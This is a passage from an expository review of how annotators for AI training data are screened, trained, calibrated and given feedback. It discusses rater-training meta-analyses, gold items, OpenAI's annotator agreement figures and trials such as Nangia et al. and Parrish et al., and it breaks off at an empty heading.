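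Two meta-analyses estimate how much frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the work on frame-of-reference training with over four times as many studies. The effect on accuracy was 0.83 in the earlier analysis and 0.50 in the later one, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80 per cent of untrained raters at an effect of 0.83, and about 69 per cent at 0.50. The lower figure is the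 better guide because it is based on far more evidence, and it is still a substantial gain for a short session.

The size of the gain also depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest improvements when accuracy was measured by correlating a rater's scores for several people with the experts' scores, one quality at a time. A constant gap between the two sets of scores doesn't affect the correlation, so this gain may help more with ranking answers than with deciding which ones pass a fixed score.

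McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the method's components separately to see which mattered. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. Teaching raters about standards increased their agreement with one another but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. If *Rater training* is right, a project that measures only agreement could wrongly conclude that this teaching improved quality, when the improvement came from the practice exercises or did not occur.

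Training also seems to matter more than assessors' professional background or the number of assessors in a team. Wirz, Melchers and colleagues compared how all three affected the accuracy of presentation ratings in a simulated hiring process with 383 participants, and found that training had the strongest effect.

These studies mostly concern people watching other people at work, and they define accuracy as closeness to scores set by experts. That definition is reasonable when experts can point to what an employee did. The same training would also bring annotators' judgements of a poem or an ethical argument closer to the experts' judgements, but it would make them more accurate only if the experts were right.

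### Hidden gold items

Annotators know they are being tested during screening and practice, so projects also mix unmarked gold items into the ordinary work to check how they behave later. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, the data company Scale mixed benchmark items with real ones and kept a running estimate of each annotator's reliability, which helped determine whether their next item was a benchmark or a real one. The project discarded unreliable annotators' work, so it paid for more judgements than it used.

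Gold items are good at catching annotators who have stopped reading but much worse at catching those who are sometimes careless. Suppose an annotator judges 200 pairs, 10 of them gold, and must get at least nine of the gold pairs right. An annotator who guesses every time will fail about 99 per cent of the time. One who guesses on a fifth of the pairs and gets the rest right will be wrong on only 10 per cent and will pass about 74 per cent of the time. An annotator who hands the work to a chatbot may well pass, since gold items tend to have obvious answers.

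Annotators also shouldn't be able to tell these items from the real ones. In the 2019 project the two looked the same at first, but they grew different as training changed the model's writing. An early version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which could have given more information per judgement, but the researchers found it hard to tell from the ratings how well an annotator was doing. A 6 where the researchers would have given a 7 may be a mistake or a defensible opinion.

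Annotators don't know which items are gold, so they learn nothing from them unless the project reports the results. In the 2019 project, researchers and annotators picked the same summary from a set of several only 38 per cent of the time. Chance agreement was well below one half, but the match was still poor. Stiennon and colleagues later noted that the project's annotators liked summaries that copied text from the original, and that the resulting model's summaries pleased the annotators but seemed fairly poor to the researchers. Checks for carelessness could not fix this, because even a careful annotator may have a different idea of a good summary.

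### Which projects reach higher agreement

Experiments on rater training use small groups and short tasks. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) is instead a meta-analysis of results from real annotation projects. It covers 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of three kinds of annotation: choosing which sense of a word a text uses, transcribing speech sounds (phonetic transcription), and marking features such as stress and intonation (prosodic transcription). Agreement averaged 81 per cent but ranged from 13 to 100.

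Trained annotators agreed 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70 per cent for untrained annotators. The amount of training also mattered. Bayerl and Paul counted two days or more as intensive and one day or less as light, and used the studies' own descriptions when no duration was given.

| Training | All three kinds | Phonetic | Prosodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 86% | 78% | 93% |
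| Light | 75% | 67% | 83% |
| None | 70% | 26% | 83% |

The overall column probably exaggerates the effect of training because it mixes different kinds of work. The paper's breakdown implies that 19 of the 32 figures for untrained annotators come from choosing word senses, while 27 of the 28 for intensively trained annotators come from transcription. The columns for a single kind of work avoid this problem, although the 26 per cent rests on only about three figures. For prosodic transcription, light training made no difference, and intensive training added ten points. Training had no significant effect in the word-sense studies, but few of them trained their annotators.

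Even within one kind of work, projects that train annotators may differ in other ways from those that don't. Studies testing the limits of agreement often used untrained annotators on purpose and reported lower agreement. Projects that meant to train software on their labels reported average agreement of 86 per cent, perhaps partly because researchers kept working until they reached a publishable figure. The meta-analysis shows that training is correlated with higher agreement, and the experiments on raters make it plausible that training is one of the causes.

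In all three kinds of work, agreement was lower when there were more categories. People find fine distinctions harder, and they match by chance less often. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper's text and its results table disagree about which coefficient belongs to the number of categories and which to the number of annotators. Still, a project that collects preferences on a five-point scale instead of as a plain choice should expect fewer exact matches, even from equally good annotators.

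Expertise mattered less consistently. Experts and novices both averaged 81 per cent agreement. Experts agreed much more when choosing word senses, at 88 per cent against 73 for novices. In prosodic transcription, experts and novices each reached 87 per cent among themselves, but mixed groups reached only 78. The novices in these studies were mostly linguistics students, so the comparison is weak evidence about untrained crowd workers. It does suggest that specialists and laypeople can each be consistent while applying different standards. Adding a few specialists to a lay team may therefore lower agreement, and the lower figure would not show which group was right.

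Bayerl and Paul also cite evidence that the effects of training fade. They recommend checking agreement repeatedly and retraining annotators at intervals, which calibration rounds are partly meant to do.

### How OpenAI screened and coached its annotators

After the disappointing match in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues kept in much closer touch with their annotators. In addition to the paid practice, they offered a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. They also dismissed the lowest performers as the project went on. Annotators for *InstructGPT*, a model that OpenAI built in 2022 to follow written instructions, needed broader judgement because people might ask the model about anything. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they noticed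 harmful answers and responded to the preferences of different demographic groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the screening favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened annotators with one another | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
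| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened annotators with one another | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

The figures for summaries come from the part of the data that researchers had labelled most. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that, across all the data used to train the reward model, annotators agreed with researchers about 73 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65 per cent for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the strongest on the easiest, and difficulty explained much of this variation. Researchers disagreed with each other about as often as annotators disagreed with them, so most of the remaining disagreement probably came from the comparisons rather than from poor preparation.

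More surprisingly, the InstructGPT figures show that unscreened annotators from the same suppliers agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did. A demanding entry test therefore does not guarantee higher agreement, though it can still be useful. OpenAI was looking for people who noticed harm and were sensitive to different groups' preferences, and such people need not agree more often about everyday answers.

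Agreement is also not a sure guide to which annotators' work is worth keeping. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of people who agreed less with the others, the reward model did not improve. OpenAI continued the coaching in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second annotator often wrote detailed feedback on a colleague's work and the colleague could respond.

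### Telling selection from learning

Screening can raise agreement even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates agree with the researchers on 85 per cent of comparisons and the other 50 on 65 per cent, an average of 75. The researchers give everyone 20 test pairs and keep the candidates who agree with them on at least 16. About 41 of the stronger candidates and 6 of the weaker ones will pass. On new pairs, those who passed will agree with the researchers 82.5 per cent of the time. If the researchers had also run a training course that had no effect, they might credit it with the gain of 7.5 points.

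Researchers may also make the opposite mistake and conclude that annotators have become careless when nobody's judgement has changed. The people who passed will have averaged about 87 per cent on the test because some of them were lucky, and their agreement then falls to 82.5 per cent on real work. This drop would hide the effect of a course that added three points.

In the most convincing design, researchers would screen people first, then randomly assign half of those who passed to practise with feedback while the other half judged the same items without it. Both halves would then judge new items whose reference labels had been fixed in advance. Since both halves went through the same selection and did the same amount of practice, a difference between them would measure the effect of feedback. The researchers would have to include people who did badly in training, because dismissing them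 would make the trained half more selected than the other.

A project that can't leave some annotators untrained for comparison can test everyone twice before training and once after, using sets of items of equal difficulty. The change between the first two tests shows how much people improve just by getting used to the task, and any further gain on the third is more likely to come from the training. The analysis has to include everyone's results, even those of people the project later drops.

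To measure the effect of selection, researchers need a comparison group of annotators who skipped the screening test, such as the one in the InstructGPT project. The researchers would have to give both groups the same training and the same items, then check how well the annotators in each group agree with one another and with the researchers.

None of these comparisons can show whether annotators have become more accurate or have only learned to imitate the researchers. To find out, researchers need some test items whose answers don't depend on taste. In a summarisation project, they could plant factual errors in some summaries and count how many the annotators find before and after training.

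## Calibration rounds during a project

Well-trained annotators still meet cases that their instructions don't cover, and the effects of training can fade over a long project. Calibration rounds are meant to address both problems. Several annotators score the same items separately, compare their scores, discuss the differences and try again on new items. The method resembles frame-of-reference training, except that in frame-of-reference training the trainer sets the target scores in advance and only the trainees' judgements are supposed to change. In a calibration round, the researchers can also rewrite the rubric if the disagreements show that it is at fault.

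### One round, step by step

Suppose three raters are scoring AI answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The organiser picks 40 answers that resemble the rest of the data, including some difficult ones, and sends them all to each rater. The raters work alone and submit their scores, with a short note on each, before they see anyone else's. The organiser keeps a copy of these first scores to measure agreement.

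The organiser then calculates each rater's average and lists the answers with the widest spread of scores. If two raters average 3.1 and the third averages 3.8, the third is probably more lenient, and the group needs to compare what each of them requires for a 4. The list of disputed answers might look like this:

| Answer | Scores | What the discussion finds | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good cake recipe with eggs, which the user had ruled out | 2, 4, 2 | One rater missed the user's condition | Nothing in the rubric |
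| Working code with no explanation | 5, 3, 4 | The rubric doesn't mention explanations | A new rule: deduct a point only if the user asked for one |
| Sound advice on a lease that never mentions local law | 4, 2, 2 | Raters disagree about what "complete" means | A clearer definition and an example |
| A joke for a wedding speech | 2, 4, 5 | The raters have different senses of humour | Nothing, and all three scores stand |

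In the discussion, each rater explains their score by pointing to the answer and the rubric. Projects also use discussion to decide the final labels of disputed items, but in a calibration round, labelling the practice answers matters less than finding a rule for scoring similar answers later.

Discussion tends to make people agree, whether or not they are right. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of chess players who each chose a move alone, discussed it online and then chose again. A chess program rated every move, so the researchers could tell whether a group had converged on a good one. Among the discussions after which a larger share of the group chose the same move, the players' choices improved in 143 and got worse in 102. Raters have no comparable check on the rules they agree on. It helps to include a few gold items and to discuss some answers on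 which everyone agreed, because a list of disagreements will not include shared mistakes.

After the discussion, the researchers write down the new rules, add the disputed answers as examples and send the revised rubric to every annotator, including those who weren't there. The annotators then score a new batch, because reusing the old one would mostly test whether they remember what the group decided. If the project has already begun collecting real data, the researchers also have to work out which earlier labels the new rules affect. For example, if they add a rule about unexplained code, they need to have the coding answers rescored.

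### When to stop, and how to notice drift

Some projects plan a fixed number of rounds, while others continue until agreement reaches a target. A target is easy to reach by luck if the batches are small. Suppose two raters truly agree on 75 per cent of items, the target is 80 per cent, and each batch has 50 items. They will reach the target in any one batch about 26 per cent of the time. If they never improve but get four attempts, the chance that at least one batch succeeds is

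1 − (1 − 0.26)⁴ ≈ 0.70

The project would then stop and report that calibration had worked. Requiring two successful batches in a row cuts the chance of a false success within four rounds to about 17 per cent. Larger batches also lower that chance. It also makes sense to look at what the raters still disagree about. If the last discussion produced no new rules and the remaining disputes are close calls or matters of taste, another round is unlikely to achieve much.

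Drift is a gradual change in how annotators apply the rubric after calibration. One annotator may become stricter after reading many good answers, or the whole team may become more lenient. A project can catch a single annotator drifting by giving some items to two or more annotators each week and watching for a fall in agreement. This won't reveal a change in the whole team, because annotators who become more lenient at the same rate will agree as often as before.

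To detect shared drift, the organiser can mix answers from the first week into later work, without labelling them as repeats, and compare the new scores with the old ones. Suppose 40 repeated answers score an average of 0.3 points higher in week six than in week one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 / √40, or about 0.13, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift is about 0.05 to 0.55 points. The team has probably become more lenient, though 40 answers are too few to estimate the change precisely. A higher average on new answers would be weaker evidence of leniency, because the chatbot that wrote them may have improved.

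### What three projects found

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected human scores for AI-generated videos of robots or human hands carrying out a task. Annotators gave each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for how plausible its physics was and one for how well it followed the instruction. They scored the physics without seeing the instruction, so a video of a robot doing the wrong thing could still get a 5 for physics if the motion looked plausible.

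Before the main annotation began, the 20 graduate-level annotators completed four practice rounds of 100 videos each. They gave scores, filled in a checklist and wrote down their evidence. Reviewers compared this work with the rubric and gave feedback on disagreements.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Agreement within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
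| Average gap in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Much of the improvement came in the last round. Exact agreement fell slightly in round three, but the average gap shrank, so the annotators had fewer large disagreements.

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Two people who picked at random among 2, 3 and 4 would match 33 per cent of the time and be within a point of each other 78 per cent of the time, which is about where the annotators started. If both moved towards the middle of the scale, giving a 3 to 70 per cent of videos at random and splitting the rest evenly between 2 and 4, they would match about 54 per cent of the time and be within a point about 96 per cent of the time. Such a move is unlikely to fully explain the rise in agreement, because the scores in the finished benchmark cover the whole scale. A chance-corrected figure for each round would have shown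 how much it contributed.

Ma and colleagues don't say whether each round used new videos or whether the four sets were equally difficult. They also had no group that practised without feedback. The annotators clearly agreed more closely by the end, but some of the gain may have come from practice, familiar videos or an easier final set.

In the chess project, calibration was for the people who labelled the players' messages. They gave each message one of nine labels for what it did, such as proposing an answer or asking for reasons. They also recorded whether the writer took a position and hedged it, and how useful the same kind of message would be from an AI system helping the group. Fourteen candidates read the guidelines and labelled the same 34 messages, and Zhu and colleagues kept the 12 who best matched a set of reference labels. The candidates saw the reference labels and revised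 their own.

Later, the researchers had 12 of the 107 finished dialogues independently relabelled as an audit. The table gives Cohen's kappa at each stage for the 12 people they kept, and for the audit.

| What annotators labelled | Before seeing the reference | After seeing it | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the message does | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Position and hedging | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
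| Usefulness from an AI system | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.884 | 0.749 |

The rise in kappa from 0.494 to 0.884 is weak evidence of what the annotators had learned, because someone who understood nothing could reach a kappa of 1 by copying the reference. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the final figure as independent agreement and describe it as a measure of how candidates responded to the reference.

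The audit is a much better guide to the finished data. It compares two sets of labels for the same dialogue rather than one person's labels with the reference, so the difference between 0.749 and 0.494 does not measure the effect of training. The differences between the three kinds of label are still informative. Agreement on hedging held up, probably because the guidelines tie it to wording such as "maybe" or "I think", which annotators can look for in any message. Usefulness has no such marker, and agreement on it was well below the post-training figure.

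The audit matters more because each finished dialogue otherwise had only one annotator. Every dialogue also contained a planted test message. All 107 test messages in the final dataset received the expected labels, which suggests that the annotators were paying attention.

The remaining project used a stronger before-and-after comparison and found a smaller gain. *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots offering mental-health support help users think for themselves or do the thinking for them. Three experts wrote a scheme of 20 attributes, including how directive a reply is and whether its empathy is accurate. Seven reviewers with graduate training in clinical psychology applied the scheme independently, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and applied it again. The researchers compared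 each reviewer's scores with the experts' consensus, counting certain neighbouring scores as a match on six attributes.

Among the six reviewers the project kept, average agreement with the experts rose from 74.2 to 78.8 per cent, a gain of 4.6 points. Individual gains ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 points. The project dropped the seventh reviewer, whose agreement fell by 0.9 points and was the lowest overall. The average gain across all seven was 3.8 points, which is the fairer estimate of how much workshop attendees improved.

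Of the six who stayed, the three with the lowest initial agreement gained between 6.0 and 7.8 points, and the other three gained between 0.8 and 3.6. The workshop may have most helped those with the most to learn, but some of those three may have been unlucky in the first round.

The two rounds used different material, according to an appendix, so the reviewers could not simply have remembered the answers. But each user message came with five chatbot replies and required 80 scores, so the 400 scores per reviewer in each round covered only five messages. If the later five were slightly easier, that alone could produce a gain of a few points. The project spent 15 hours on reviewer introductions and reliability workshops, compared with 163 hours on the main annotation, so even a small real improvement might have been worth the time.

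| Comparison | New items at the end? | Independent final scores? | Uncalibrated control group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, four rounds | Not stated | Probably | None reported |
| Zhu and colleagues, after training | No | No, annotators had seen the reference | None reported |
| Zhu and colleagues, later audit | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Badawi and colleagues, two rounds | Yes, according to the appendix | Yes | None reported |

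The largest increase in kappa came from the comparison with the fewest safeguards. The projects differed in task and starting point, so this doesn't prove that the weak design caused the increase. It is still a good reason not to expect gains that large when annotators move on to new items.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would randomly divide, say, 48 annotators into 16 groups of three. Everyone would score one batch alone. Eight groups would then hold a calibration discussion, while the members of the other eight spent the same time rereading the rubric and reviewing their scores by themselves. Everyone would then score a second batch alone. Half the groups in each condition would receive the two batches in reverse order, so that any difference in difficulty between the batches would cancel out.

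The estimated effect of calibration is

(A_after − A_before, calibrated) − (A_after − A_before, control)

where A is agreement. If agreement rises from 60 to 74 per cent in the calibrated groups and from 60 to 67 per cent in the control groups, calibration added 7 points. A project without a control group would have reported 14.

The analysis should treat each group, rather than each person, as one observation, because the three people in a discussion influence one another. It should also measure agreement between people from different groups. One group might decide that unexplained code deserves a 3 and another that it deserves a 5. Agreement would rise within both groups, but their combined scores would be no more consistent than before.

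If the calibrated groups may change the rubric, the experiment needs a third set of groups that receive the revised rubric but hold no discussion. If these groups do as well as the ones that revised it, a project could calibrate a few annotators and send their rubric to hundreds of others. If they do worse, the discussion taught annotators something that the rubric left out. To test accuracy as well as agreement, the researchers would also need reference labels set beforehand by specialists who take no part in the discussions.

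### Feedback through an intermediary

Projects that hire annotators through a company may not be able to hold such discussions. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. The annotators wrote conversations with an AI system that looks up passages in a collection of documents before it answers. They asked the questions, searched for better passages and corrected the answers, aiming to produce conversations that were difficult for the system.

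Seven annotators worked at IBM, as the researchers did, and could ask them questions by message or video call. Another 40 worked for an outside company and sent their questions through an intermediary, who met weekly with the researchers and decided how to relay their feedback to the annotators. After a pilot in which both groups wrote conversations that were too easy, the researchers revised the instructions, added examples, and discussed the changes with the in-house group in online meetings.

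| Average per conversation | Outside, pilot | Outside, main task | In-house, pilot | In-house, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Corrected answers | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 17.1 |

Much of the in-house group's very large apparent lead comes from writing longer conversations. The share of answers that needed correcting rose from about 28 to 71 per cent in the outside group and from about 41 to 92 per cent in the in-house group, so both improved by similar amounts on this measure. However, the outside group's figures for the main task somewhat overstate its performance because they leave out the 309 of 800 conversations that the company's own checkers had rejected.

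In a later review, 87 per cent of the in-house conversations passed, compared with 69 per cent of the outside ones. The in-house annotators did the reviewing and may have preferred their own group's work. They were also generally more experienced, and they earned an hourly wage, while the outside annotators were paid for each accepted conversation, which gave them a reason to work quickly. The outside annotators reported spending 30 to 45 minutes on a conversation, compared with 60 to 75 for the in-house group. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. Direct feedback may well have helped, but the 18-point difference can't be attributed to it alone.

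The stronger argument for direct contact is that the researchers learned from it. They used the in-house annotators' questions to rewrite the guidelines and video tutorials for everyone else. Many of the faults in the outside group's early conversations involved difficulties that the in-house annotators had already raised, but the outside group never sent back comments on the tutorials.

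## Controlled trials of expert feedback to question writers

Rosenthal and colleagues did not assign annotators to their two groups at random. Several other teams have used random assignment, or something close to it, to test whether feedback improves what crowd workers write.

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial closest to the work of alignment projects. Crowd workers wrote reading-comprehension questions under four sets of working conditions, or protocols. The researchers wanted questions that people could answer reliably but that would be hard for AI models.

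### Four protocols for one writing task

The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one protocol. In every protocol, the basic task was to read a passage and write two multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each. Only one option could be right, and the others had to look plausible to someone who had read the passage carelessly.

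| Protocol | What the researchers added to the writing task |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Justification | Writers explained in one to three sentences how to reach the answer and what made the question hard |
| Expert | A tutorial and three practice rounds, with experts grading the questions and the best writers going on |
| Crowd | The same, except that promoted crowd workers took over the grading after the first practice round |

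The tutorial for the expert and crowd protocols began with two quizzes. Workers saw pairs of questions and picked the one that was less ambiguous, harder or more creative, or had better wrong answer options. They got immediate feedback on the first quiz but not on the second, which the researchers used as a test. Each worker then wrote four questions, and three experts graded them. The top 60 per cent of workers could continue.

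Each practice round produced 400 to 500 questions. In the expert protocol, the three experts graded at least four questions per worker in every round, using a short rubric:

| What the grader decided | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is the question answerable and unambiguous? | Yes, no, or yes but with the wrong answer marked as correct |
| How closely would someone need to read the passage? | Five levels, from not at all to possibly more than once |
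| How creative is the question? | Four levels |
| Does it have distracting wrong answers? | Yes or no |

After each round, the top 80 per cent of writers stayed in the project. They received a bonus and a message that compared their difficulty and creativity scores with the average, quoted any questions that graders had found ambiguous, and listed their best and worst work. The writers did not revise the criticised questions, and the researchers left the practice questions out of the final dataset, so the feedback could only help with later questions.

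Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, 20 per cent qualified for the final round. The cut-offs alone would have kept about 31 per cent (0.6 × 0.8³), so some workers probably dropped out by choice.

Writers in each protocol produced about 1,500 questions for the final dataset. A separate group of crowd workers answered these questions, shuffled together. Ten people answered each of 500 questions per protocol. The researchers used four of these answers and the writer's own to settle which option was correct, and the other six to estimate how accurate people were. They dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most people called invalid.

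### Harder questions, by the standards of 2021

Nangia and colleagues tested two language models on the questions: RoBERTa, which they had trained on a large set of exam questions, and UnifiedQA, which other researchers had trained on 15 collections of questions. The table gives the gap between human and model accuracy in percentage points. A larger gap means the questions were harder for the model relative to people.

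| Protocol | RoBERTa, all questions | UnifiedQA, all questions | RoBERTa, unanimous questions | UnifiedQA, unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Justification | 8.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd | 11.3 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert | 12.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

The study's main conclusion is based on the questions with unanimous answers, where ambiguity is least likely. The expert protocol roughly doubled the gap for both models on these questions.

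Both models and their scores are long out of date, and a question that RoBERTa got wrong in 2021 may be trivial for a current model. The comparison between protocols is still useful because the same two models answered questions from all four groups of writers.

The samples are fairly small. If every question counts as an independent observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expert protocol's advantage over the baseline is about 2 to 12 points with RoBERTa and about 0 to 8 with UnifiedQA. The true uncertainty is greater because each writer contributed many questions.

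The expert protocol also made answers harder to guess without seeing the question. A RoBERTa model trained on only the passage and the four options picked the right option 69.9 per cent of the time on baseline items and 52.0 per cent on expert items. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

Asking writers to justify their questions achieved little. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48 were copies or near-copies of others. Nearly all of those were trivial, such as saying that the question required deep knowledge. The rest were generally much better. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave open whether justifications would help in a project that screened out careless writers or paid for good explanations.

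Feedback from promoted crowd workers was less effective than feedback from experts, probably because the promoted workers' grades were less consistent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for their grades and 0.65 for the experts'.

The timing of the improvement also points to the experts. Nangia and colleagues estimated how hard each question was by giving it to 90 versions of various language models and applying item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

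P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. If a is 1 and g is 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty will be right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a model two units more able will be right about 91 per cent of the time. In the crowd protocol, difficulty rose most between the first and second practice rounds, and the grading between those rounds was the only grading of practice questions that experts had done.

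However, instructing writers to target particular kinds of reasoning, such as causes or the order of events, may be a cheaper way to get hard questions than expert feedback. Writers for two older datasets, CosmosQA and QuAIL, had such instructions, and their questions were harder than those from any of the four protocols. The older datasets also used different kinds of passages, so the comparison is only suggestive. Within the trial, much of the added difficulty seems to have come from longer and subtler answer options. Options averaged 9.1 words in the expert protocol and 3.7 at baseline. In the expert protocol, 15 per cent of questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3 per cent at baseline.

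### The questions people disagreed about

Expert feedback also made the questions harder for people. Human accuracy fell from 95.9 per cent at baseline to 92.8 per cent, and the share of questions with unanimous answers fell from 71 per cent (340 of 482) to 58 per cent (271 of 464). Across all the questions that ten people answered, the gap for UnifiedQA was slightly smaller in the expert protocol than at baseline. The expert protocol had a clear advantage with this model only after the researchers removed the disputed questions.

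The published figures make it possible to work out what happened on the questions without unanimous answers.

| Questions without unanimous answers | Baseline | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 142 | 193 |
| Human accuracy | 88% | 84% |
| UnifiedQA accuracy | 84% | 86% |

On the disputed expert questions, UnifiedQA matched the accepted answer slightly more often than the human majority did. Nangia and colleagues think people made more mistakes because the questions were harder. Some of the questions may instead have been ambiguous, since pressure to write subtle wrong answers can produce options that are partly right. The accuracy figures can't separate these explanations, so someone would have to reread the disputed questions and decide whether the passage settles each one.

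Discarding disputed questions is reasonable for a test set, but it requires collecting more questions and having enough people answer each one. If the trial had used every question, UnifiedQA's results would have shown no benefit from the expert feedback.

The trial also cannot show how much the feedback itself contributed. The researchers assigned workers at random, but the final questions from the expert protocol came only from writers who remained after four cuts, while the baseline had no cuts. Those writers had also practised more and earned bonuses for qualifying, so the difference between the expert protocol and the baseline combines the effects of feedback, selection, practice and bonuses. The comparison between the expert and crowd protocols is a little more specific, because both used practice, bonuses and cuts, and differed mainly in who did the grading. Even so, better grading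 could have helped by teaching writers more or by selecting better ones.

### What the feedback cost

| Protocol | Cost per question |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 |
| Justification | $2.00 |
| Expert, payments to workers only | $3.76 |
| Expert, including the experts' time | $4.23 |
| Crowd | $5.00 |

The experts spent an average of 30 minutes per worker on grading, so Nangia and colleagues tried having crowd workers grade the questions instead. This was more expensive, because the project paid five promoted workers 50 cents each to grade every question. It was also less effective.

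Most of the expert protocol's extra cost was for training, a one-time expense. The extra $2.48 per question comes to about $3,900 over the 1,580 questions in the final round. Once trained, writers cost $1.75 per question, the same as at baseline. If the same writers had written ten times as many questions, the average cost per question, including expert time, would have fallen to about $2.00.

Whether the training is worth it depends on what the project counts as a useful question. If it wants questions that people answer unanimously and RoBERTa gets wrong, about 27 of the 500 sampled baseline questions qualify, at about $33 each, compared with about 40 of 500 in the expert protocol, at about $53 each. For a dataset of this size, it would have been cheaper to collect more baseline questions and discard most of them. But each useful question from writers who are already trained costs only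 about $22, so the expert protocol would become cheaper overall at just under 5,000 questions if the writers kept up their standard. These figures leave out the cost of having other people answer the questions. Including it would favour the expert protocol, because fewer of its questions go to waste.

### Advice to a whole group of writers

Experts can save time by looking for common weaknesses and giving all the writers the same advice. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested this with a task called natural language inference. Writers read a short text and write one statement that is definitely correct, one that may be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. Given "Jenny loves all animals", "Jenny loves cats" is correct and "Jenny hates dogs" is incorrect. Crowd workers tend to fall into habits, such as using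 "not" or "never" in the incorrect statement, and a model can learn to guess which statement is incorrect from these words without using the text.

The researchers gave applicants a writing test and divided the 121 who passed into three groups of similar skill. The assignment was not quite random, because three people didn't want to use a chatroom and so could not join the group that had one. Each group wrote about 3,500 statements a week for five weeks. The baseline group worked without advice.

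Five of the researchers, all trained in linguistics, examined the other two groups' statements after each round. They banned words that gave away the label and offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for statements that met a challenge, such as using none of the main words in the text. One of these groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

To measure difficulty, the researchers trained a RoBERTa model only on MNLI, an older dataset, and tested it on the workers' statements. An early version of the paper reports the model's cumulative accuracy over the rounds on statements that other workers had checked, about 500 per group in each round.

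| Checked statements up to | Baseline | Linguists' advice | Advice and chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, before any advice | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Round 5 | 87% | 82% | 84% |

Parrish and colleagues' headline result is that the advised group's data was five points harder than the baseline group's by the end, but it was already two points harder in round one, before the linguists had given any advice. Relative to the baseline group, difficulty rose by about three points for the advised group and five for the group with the chatroom. The advised groups' statements also gave away the label less often.

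Selection is less likely to explain the results here than in the reading-question trial. All the writers had passed the same test, and the researchers disqualified only eight people during the project: three from the baseline group, three from the advised group and two from the group with the chatroom. It is therefore more plausible that a project can use instructions and incentives to change what people write without replacing the writers.

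Workers again disagreed more about harder statements. Workers other than the writer confirmed the intended label for 93.7 per cent of baseline statements, 89.8 per cent of the advised group's and 91.4 per cent of the chatroom group's. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.71 for the baseline to 0.66 for the advised group and 0.64 for the chatroom group.

The advice cost proportionally far less than grading individual writers. The linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week on it, compared with one hour a week to monitor the baseline group. At $40 an hour, this raised the price of a statement by 31 per cent, from about 38 to 50 cents, whereas expert feedback in the reading-question trial raised the price by 142 per cent. Part of the saving is because the linguists' work depended on the number of rounds, while individual grading takes longer with every additional writer.

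The chatroom had no measurable benefit, though it took another 8 to 10 hours a week and raised the price to about 60 cents. Only about half of the group took part, even though the researchers paid them to. Crowd workers paid per item have less reason to stop and talk than Rosenthal and colleagues' in-house annotators had.

### Harder questions as training data

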